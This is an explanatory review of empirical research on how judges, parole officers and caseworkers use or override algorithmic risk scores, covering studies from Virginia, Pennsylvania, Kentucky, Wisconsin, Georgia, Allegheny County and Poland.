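A defendant who scores below the cutoff is recommended for diversion, with a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the worksheet's cover page. Diversion means probation or another sentence outside custody if the guidelines call for jail, and it can also mean a shorter jail term if they call for more than a year in prison. The judge can find the score on a later page, but it only ranks the defendant against others and doesn't give a percentage chance of reoffending.

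Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff to measure the effect of the tick. Suppose the cutoff were 35 points. A defendant with 34 points would get the recommendation and one with 35 would not, though the two would be about equally risky. Sentences should rise gradually with the score, so a sudden jump at 35 would suggest that the recommendation caused it. They also checked that defendants' ages, races and criminal records did not change abruptly at the cutoff. An abrupt change might have meant that officials were adjusting scores to get the result they wanted.

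Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. In the appendix to the later journal article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

A recommendation for diversion influenced judges, but they often did not follow it. They diverted 44 per cent of the defendants with a recommendation and 16 per cent of those without one. Prosecutors in effect made some of these decisions, since plea agreements in Virginia often fix the sentence.

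### Why incarceration did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's overall effect by comparing nonviolent offenders who qualified for a score with other felony defendants who did not, before and after July 2002. If incarceration fell equally in both groups, something other than the score was probably responsible, so only a change in the first group beyond the change in the second counts as the score's effect. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the score, as they had in the preceding years.

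Stevenson and Doleac studied 64,675 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004 and estimated that the score raised incarceration by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The score may have had no effect on incarceration, but it is unlikely to have lowered it by even one point.

The score could affect sentences at the cutoff without changing the total because judges also reacted to a blank box. Virginia had meant a ticked box as a reason for leniency and gave no advice about a blank one, but judges seem to have taken a blank box as a warning. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest.

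Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended range. The 2019 working paper found that sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24 per cent afterwards. Judges gave high-scoring defendants longer sentences, but they shortened the sentences of low-scoring defendants by more, perhaps because a low score protected judges from blame for leniency. Rape cases were a small part of the data, so the size of this effect is less certain.

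Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in crime, though moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should at least have produced one by keeping the people most likely to reoffend locked up for longer. In the appendix to their journal article, the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they counted the three years from release instead, the rise was 1.6 points and statistically significant.

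Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend after release, an effect that would have cancelled the benefit of holding them. Defendants just above the cutoff, who spent more time in custody, were less likely to face new felony charges even seven years after sentencing.

Weak forecasts are a better explanation. Given two randomly chosen defendants, one who reoffended and one who did not, Virginia's score ranks the reoffender as riskier about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a rival score using more data and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, but it reached only 59 per cent. The main limit was apparently that the recorded facts are weak predictors of future crime, which a more sophisticated formula could not fix.

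### Youth as a risk and as a reason for leniency

Judges were also reluctant to lock up young people, who received especially high risk scores. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in custody five or more times as an adult added only 9. Young people do reoffend more often, so including age improved the forecast. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment, because young people are more impulsive and less to blame, and because many grow out of crime.

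Stevenson and Doleac repeated the before-and-after comparison separately for defendants under 23 and for older ones. After judges began receiving the score, the incarceration rate for younger defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. They then simulated full compliance, in which every defendant below the cutoff received a sentence without custody and everyone else's sentence depended only on the score and the guidelines' recommendation. With full compliance, the relative rise for younger defendants would have been 15 percentage points.

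Estimates in the journal article's appendix are mostly between 4 and 5 points, which supports the first figure. The second figure depends on what counts as compliance. The simulated rise was about 16 points under a rule close to the original one, but 8 points under a rule that gave low-risk defendants facing prison 12 months in jail instead of no custody and kept the actual sentences of defendants above the cutoff. In every version, judges' overrides spared many young people who would have been locked up under strict use of the score.

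Stevenson and Doleac think judges made these overrides because they had a different aim, not because they mispredicted risk. Among defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants, and women received sentences about 12 per cent shorter than men. These gaps barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for their own risk estimate, so judges were probably not responding to recorded signs of low risk that Virginia's score had missed. Judges may still have underestimated how often young people reoffend, but a simple mistake is the less likely explanation because leniency towards the young is an old and openly defended practice.

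In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Three of the four simulations in the appendix lowered the incarceration rate, by 7 to 19 percentage points. The fourth raised it by 5 points, probably because it gave each defendant above the cutoff the average sentence for that score, which jailed people whom judges had diverted.

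Virginia could have avoided part of this conflict by leaving age out of the score or setting a separate cutoff for young defendants. Either change would have made the tool worse at picking out the people least likely to reoffend. The state instead used age as an ordinary predictor, which left judges to resolve the conflict case by case.

### Mixed findings on race

Virginia's score did not include race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Previous incarceration contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by unemployment. The state removed employment and marital status from the score in 2013, and Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in racial disparity.

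Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a racial gap in scores would not necessarily widen the gap in sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparity in sentencing changed statewide after 2002, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. But the 2019 working paper found that, among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences lengthened by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. Those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the same would not necessarily happen if all judges used the score more.

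Judges' overrides did not protect Black defendants as they did young ones. With the same score, recommended sentence and judge, Black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer. If judges had always followed the score, that kind of unequal treatment would have ended, but the racial gap in scores would have been built into every decision. In simulations, the net effect on Black defendants' relative incarceration rate ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3, and none of the estimates was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The effect on young defendants was much clearer because harsher sentences would have replaced judges' leniency.

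### How use of the score faded

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent by 2017. The commission raised the cutoff by three points in 2004, which let slightly riskier people into the low-risk group and may explain a small part of this decline in diversion.

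Judges may have paid attention to the score at first because of their training and its novelty, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of the judges always or almost always considered the score, and 38 per cent relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the score to going to a psychic.

### The text box in Pennsylvania

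Pennsylvania's judges hardly used their risk-score tool even when it was new. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in the state's criminal justice system, including 15 judges. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". In an early analysis, the state's sentencing commission found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

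Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, which is a small sample. Those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than most of their colleagues, so the interviews may understate how many judges were unaware of the tool or indifferent to it.

The interviews suggest that such behaviour came from three features of how the courts and the commission worked. Pruss rejects the common explanation that people distrust algorithms or fear losing power to them, because in this case even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool.

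The first was local practice. The tool gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points and sorts defendants into low, typical and high risk, but it does not recommend a sentence. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, it prompts the judge to seek more information, usually a presentence report, which might help her decide whether a sentence other than prison would be suitable. The prompt can therefore change a sentence only if the judge orders a report she would not otherwise have ordered and the report changes her mind. Counties differ widely in how often judges order these reports and what the reports contain, and the prompt adds nothing where judges already order them routinely.

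The commission had also weakened the tool in response to criticism, removing the most controversial features one by one. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, which were overwhelmingly negative, and many critics warned that the tool would worsen racial bias. An earlier version showed judges the risk score and how the defendant compared with others, but the final version shows only the words "Additional Information" or "NA". Low-risk and high-risk defendants get the same words, so a judge cannot tell from the box whether the defendant is a candidate for leniency or severity.

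The third problem was poor communication with judges about the tool. Probation departments expected to write more reports and had objected to the added work, but they received no extra resources. An outside audit in 2019 tested the tool's accuracy and fairness, but its projections assumed that judges would follow every prompt. The legislature had ordered the tool in 2010 and the state spent a decade developing it, but most of the judges Pruss met did not use it.

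Judges can also cite a score without letting it guide them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that the judges selectively cited scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. A court could therefore record frequent use of a tool even if the tool had changed few decisions.

### Kentucky's default of lenient bail

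Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see whether a defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial was low, moderate or high. A 2011 law then required them to consider that prediction. It also set a default of releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but judges could override it and demand money bail.

The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) introduces judges to Megan Stevenson's evaluation of the law as a whole. Bail decisions changed considerably, but pretrial release rose only slightly, perhaps partly because some defendants whom judges excused from paying bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes in bail decisions then faded as judges returned to their old habits, much as use of the score faded in Virginia.

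Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The same prediction can lead to different recommendations. If a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court, one state might advise release and another might advise bail. In June 2011, Kentucky added a recommendation but kept its method of predicting risk.

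Only low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got the new recommendation, so Albright compared them with high-risk defendants before and after the law. Lenient bail rose by 50 per cent in the two lower-risk groups and by about 40 per cent among defendants near the border between moderate and high risk.

Some of that increase could have come from judges who began looking at the predictions because the law now required it. To estimate how often judges already used them, Albright compared defendants on either side of the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had treated these two groups differently even before the law, which suggested that they were already using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. After accounting for the other 20 per cent, Albright found that the recommendation itself made lenient bail 30–40 per cent more likely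 in marginal cases. If judges had been giving lenient bail to 50 of every 100 such defendants, they would now give it to between 65 and 70.

Albright also looked at people charged with minor crimes who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A "low risk" label gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. The recommendation must have affected judges in some way other than by informing them, and Albright suggests that it reduced the blame they would face if a released defendant caused trouble. The data end in 2013, so they do not show how long this effect lasted.

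The result applies to sentencing guidelines too. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied cases in which officials had miscalculated the guideline recommendation. When the recommended sentence was too high or too low as a result, the judge's sentence tended to move in the same direction. This is stronger evidence of anchoring than the federal averages, because the mistakes changed the recommendations without changing the crimes.

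In another version of the paper, Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail, because some judges followed it more than others. Pruss reads Albright's earlier work as showing that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the wider gap largely to differences between regions.

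Regional differences can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in two counties give lenient bail to 40 per cent of lower-risk defendants. After the law, judges in the first county raise that to 80 per cent and judges in the second change nothing. If three-quarters of white defendants and one-quarter of Black defendants are in the first county, the share given lenient bail rises to 70 per cent for white defendants but only 50 per cent for Black defendants, creating a 20-point gap where there was none.

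## Whether overriding an algorithm improves decisions

Albright showed that an algorithm's recommendation can change bail decisions in Kentucky, but such changes don't necessarily improve the decisions. To find out whether a judge was right to override a recommendation, researchers need to know how the defendant would have behaved under the opposite decision, which court records don't show.

### The missing outcomes

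A court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve.

One simple way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. Suppose a judge sees ten defendants with the same score, releases six, and detains four because something in their files worried her. If she was right to worry, the four are riskier than the six. This method treats both groups as equally risky, so it assumes that what she noticed didn't help predict risk, when researchers are trying to test whether it did.

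Randomly assigning defendants to judges offers a better solution, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 70 per cent of defendants, and 12 per cent of those misbehave. A second releases 80 per cent, of whom 13 per cent misbehave, and a third releases 90 per cent, of whom 14 per cent do. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate that 15 per cent would misbehave if judges released everyone. The estimate is more reliable if some judges already release nearly everyone, because the line then needs little extending.

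Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an influential 2018 simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency among judges. In the simulation, an algorithm that chose whom to release could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without increasing jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, which suggests that the judges applied their own standards inconsistently.

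But the simulation replaced the judges, so it could not show how they would use an algorithm's advice or whether they would be right to reject it. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to them. Whether using the algorithm everywhere was better depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

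### How 62 bail judges compared with their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges had an algorithm's advice. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as earlier convictions and age at first arrest. It gives the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6 and release otherwise.

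Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the scores.

A strict judge usually sees less misconduct among the people she releases than a lenient judge does, even if she is no better at recognising risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 75 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 75 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Any difference between the two results had to come from disagreement about which people were risky, rather than how many to release.

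| Who chooses | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 83% | 15.9% |
| Random choice | Any | 14.7% |
| The algorithm's recommendations | 84.5% | 13.8% |

Releasing defendants at random gives the same result at any release rate because it leaves the mix of defendants unchanged. The judges' figure is higher than the random one, which implies that the people they detained were on average less risky than those they released. But the random figure is an estimate with a margin of error of about two points, so the gap could be due to chance.

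The gap between judges and the algorithm is better established. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69 per cent did worse than random choice, with margins of error of about 12 and 28 points respectively. It is therefore fairly certain that most judges did worse than the algorithm, but the share who did worse than random choice could be from about two-fifths to nearly all.

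The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. The published article by Angelova and colleagues (2025) gives the same split. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, in that they released white and non-white defendants at more similar rates when the two groups were equally likely to misbehave.

These differences between judges persisted over time, which suggests they were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues used the earlier half of each judge's cases to predict how the judge would compare with the algorithm in the later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was predicted to be one percentage point above the algorithm's was in fact about 0.7 points above it. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict which judges would do well, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

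### What the better judges noticed

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to see what separated good judges from bad ones. Because the estimates for individual judges were imprecise, the better group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, which made it broader than the 10 per cent who beat the algorithm. Misconduct rates under these judges were on average 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while those under the weaker group were 3.5 points above.

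The better and weaker judges used the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models produced almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In terms of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, the better judges gained from unrecorded facts (U), while noise (ε) worsened the weaker judges' decisions more than U improved them.

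Judges relied mainly on the written reports, so the researchers could examine much of the information that the algorithm had left out. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports contained real warning signs, such as a violent charge involving an adult. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race.

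Judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 points in the second shift. The better judges' release rates did not change. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on non-white defendants and did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people released.

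The better judges may not have succeeded through prediction alone. They ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and supervision 13 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, the study counts this as the judge correctly identifying a low-risk person, though she may have identified a high-risk one and reduced the risk.

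### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted his behaviour accurately and released him for another reason. This makes the quality of overrides in sentencing very hard to measure. For example, a study that counted only new crimes would treat the leniency of Virginia's judges towards young offenders as a mistake.

Bail law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gives judges a much narrower task than sentencing does. Judges should release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and they may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. A judge could legitimately give a young defendant a shorter sentence because he is less to blame, but could not release him before trial for that reason.

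Judges might ignore the law, or care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct separately, and again with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society. In the weighted analysis, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were favouring some groups. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group.

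Such checks can't detect favouritism based on facts missing from the data, so a judge who quietly favours defendants with small children would look like a poor predictor. But it is hard to think of an aim that would make a judge harsher for only a few shifts after an unrelated violent case. A judge who does pursue some other aim may predict well, but she is still doing worse than the algorithm at the task the law gave her.

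### The randomised trial in Dane County

The override study depends on extrapolating from lenient judges. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, relied less on extrapolation because the cases that came with an algorithm's advice were chosen at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judicial officers at first hearings saw this advice in a randomly selected half of cases.

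*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the advice and 58 per cent when she did not. But outcomes barely differed, and 28 per cent of defendants in cases with the tool committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent in the others. The tool also had no detectable effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

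*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial, in more detail.

| | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the tool's advice 70 per cent of the time when they had not seen it, and 5.6 percentage points more often when they had. That increase is the tool's influence, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the tool 70 per cent of the time. Judges imposed cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases whether or not they saw the advice, so it changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many people did.

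Ben-Michael and colleagues then checked for two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who goes on to misbehave, which courts can count. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe false positives directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare their number between the two groups, because groups of equal size should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 600 people in one group get a signature bond and behave well, compared with 590 in the other. The second group must then have about ten more false positives, even though the total in each group is unknown.

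Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either kind of error between judges with the tool and judges without it. Even the best rule they found for when to show judges the recommendation would have reduced the error rate for new crime by only about one percentage point.

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why the tool made so little difference. The first is that it predicted poorly, since defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail decisions rarely change what defendants do. They estimated that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If the tool moves 13 in 100 high-scoring defendants from a signature bond to cash bail, and 5 per cent of those 13 respond, it prevents misconduct by less than one of the 100.

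### Why the tool alone did worse than judges in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made every decision. It would have imposed cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judges' 25 per cent, and would have produced more false positives. Because the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, they could only calculate a range for the difference. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool was harsher than the judges but not detectably better at avoiding false negatives.

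This result may differ from that of the override study, in which the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies set the algorithm's cutoff differently. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the tool's own cutoff. Only about 5 per cent of defendants in the Wisconsin data committed a new violent crime. A tool that imposes bail on 36 per cent will therefore have at least 31 false positives for violent crime per 100 defendants, even if it ranks everyone perfectly. Judges who impose bail on 25 per cent could have as few as 20. Much of the tool's poor result may reflect the county's cutoff rather than how well the tool ranked people.

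The comparison also depends on how bad one considers each error. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges were clearly better than the tool only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 0.35 times as much as a violent crime that bail might have prevented. If one such crime is considered worse than three unnecessary bail orders, the data don't clearly show whether judges or the tool did better. For missed court dates, judges were clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date.

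The quality of the tools probably mattered too. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm's scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more complex machine-learning model. In Dane County, the scores did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones, so judges who overrode them were ignoring less accurate advice.

### How much the tools have changed decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. The most favourable evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the tools were associated with slightly less incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight, even though it covers only one county and one tool.

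Laboratory experiments also found small effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. People in both experiments presumably rejected some good advice.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it is too early to say whether better technology would change the results, because courts have mostly used simple checklists. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the facts of the Wisconsin cases to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judges imposed it. Much stronger models are now available, so that test is weak evidence of what current AI could do.

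### Overrides in parole supervision

Parole officers in Georgia use a risk score from 1 to 10 to decide how closely to supervise people released from prison. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores of 1–5, high supervision for 6–8 and specialised supervision for 9–10. Officers can override the recommendation in either direction. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of the cutoffs, in *Striking a Balance*.

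| Officer's choice | People | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose closer supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

After accounting for recorded differences between the groups they compared, Assamidanov and Powell estimated that closer supervision than recommended was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Lighter supervision than recommended made no detectable difference to rearrest. They conclude that officers recognised people who needed more attention and could safely give others less.

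The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from bail. Assamidanov and Powell say officers were assigned at random, but their main estimates compare people who received an override with people who did not, and officers chose who got one. They argue that officers picked riskier people for closer supervision, which would make the true benefit larger than they estimate. But the people officers picked were slightly older and had fewer felony arrests on average, though more arrests for violence, so they may have been less likely to reoffend even without the override.

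When Georgia's parole officers override the algorithm to supervise someone more closely, the supervision itself can affect the outcome, much as drug treatment can for a released defendant. Fewer rearrests could mean that officers chose the right people, or that closer supervision would have helped anyone. Georgia could tell which by supervising some parolees more closely at random and comparing how much they benefit with how much the people chosen by officers do.

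## Rubber-stamping: what officials do when the recommendation is wrong

Georgia's parole officers overrode about a quarter of the recommendations in Assamidanov and Powell's data. When Poland introduced an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups, staff overrode fewer than 1 in 100 of its results. The Polish staff may have been rubber-stamping, but careful officials with an excellent tool would also rarely override it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what officials do when the recommendation is wrong.

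### Using known mistakes as a test

Suppose 4 of 100 recommendations are wrong and two offices each override four, so both have an overall adherence rate of 96 per cent. The first office overrides exactly the four wrong ones, so its adherence rate when the recommendation is wrong is zero. The second office is rubber-stamping, because it picks its four at random and its adherence rate is about 96 per cent whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

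An official who ignores the tool can also pass this test. If her own decisions are sound, they will match right recommendations more often than wrong ones. So researchers also need to show that the tool changes what officials decide.

Researchers can seldom prove that a guideline range or a risk score was wrong, but they can check the arithmetic more easily. If an official adds up the points incorrectly, researchers can work out what the system's rules would have recommended and compare that with what the decision-maker saw. This comparison only identifies calculation errors, and a correctly calculated recommendation can still be bad advice.

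### Miscalculated guidelines in Maryland

Maryland's judges receive a worksheet with an advisory guideline recommendation, and the officials who fill it in sometimes make mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found that sentences tended to be longer when a mistake raised the recommendation and shorter when a mistake lowered it.

However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises evidence that judges were more likely to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent crimes and tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

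Suppose the correct recommendation for two similar assaults is 36 months, but one worksheet gives 24 and the other 48. If judges behave as they did in the study, the errors will probably shorten the first defendant's sentence by more than they lengthen the second's.

The judges may have checked high recommendations more carefully, but they could have produced the same pattern without noticing any mistakes. A judge who finds the guidelines too harsh will go below 48 months whether or not 48 is correct, and she will have no reason to question 24. This explanation is plausible because federal and Minnesota judges who depart from the guideline range also go below it much more often than above it. If this explanation is right, Maryland's judges corrected only the mistakes that conflicted with their own views.

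### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault created a similar test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which is the highest score for any child in the case. The score comes from two statistical models that use public records, such as the family's history with child welfare services and the criminal courts. They predict whether officials will later remove the child from home and whether someone will call about the child again.

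If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still close the case if her supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the tool could treat a parent with a long history as having none. Other information had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls the county was legally required to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse.

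The tool did influence which cases the workers sent for investigation. The overall share they sent stayed at about 45 per cent after its introduction, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. But among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share sent rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers also responded differently to right and wrong scores.

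| What the worker saw | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers closed 43 per cent of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all cases with that label. They sent the other 57 per cent for investigation, but would have sent some of those without the label, because most errors in the scores were small and many of the families' correct scores would have been close to the cutoff. To find out how many investigations the mistake caused, researchers would have to compare these families with unlabelled ones whose correct scores were similar.

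Workers were especially good at catching scores that were too low. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The findings usually supported their decisions to investigate. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15 per cent of the others. This comparison isn't possible for families that workers decided not to investigate.

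When a score was too high, however, workers sent the case for investigation about as often as cases with the same score and no error, except in the highest band. Call workers may worry more about missing a child in danger than about ordering an unnecessary visit, which would give them more reason to question a low score than a high one. That would be the reverse of the pattern in Maryland, where judges were more willing to accept recommendations that were too low than too high.

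### Why the two groups may have reacted differently

Allegheny's workers had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation. They heard the call and could open the same public records that the tool used, which still showed a parent's earlier cases when the tool counted them as zero. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the information and the training helped, but they could not test either, because every worker had access to the records and the study did not compare workers with different training.

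The tool also showed a score without explaining it. If it had listed the facts behind each score, a worker might have noticed that a long history appeared as zero and reported the fault. But she might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

A judge in Maryland also knows a good deal about the case, but this knowledge is less useful for detecting a miscalculated guideline. An Allegheny worker can realise that a child is in danger without knowing the correct score. The Maryland judge may think that 48 months is too long, but she has to redo the worksheet to discover that the guideline recommends 36, because the range expresses the commission's policy and she cannot work it out from the facts of the crime alone. This difference would explain why calculation errors affected sentences more than they affected Allegheny's investigations, though the two studies used such different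 measures that it is hard to say how large the gap was.

Many governments rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight, including documents about the Allegheny tool. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Maryland fits that conclusion better than Allegheny. But even Allegheny's workers, who had the original records and experience of deciding without the tool, were much better at catching one kind of mistake than the other.

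### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile I mostly got help finding vacancies, and those in profile III could not use most programmes. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 2 per cent were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

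A clerk interviewed the person and chose from fixed answers on a screen. The software added data from the person's registration, such as age and education, gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, and proposed a profile. The clerk could accept the profile without explanation but had to enter a detailed justification to change it.

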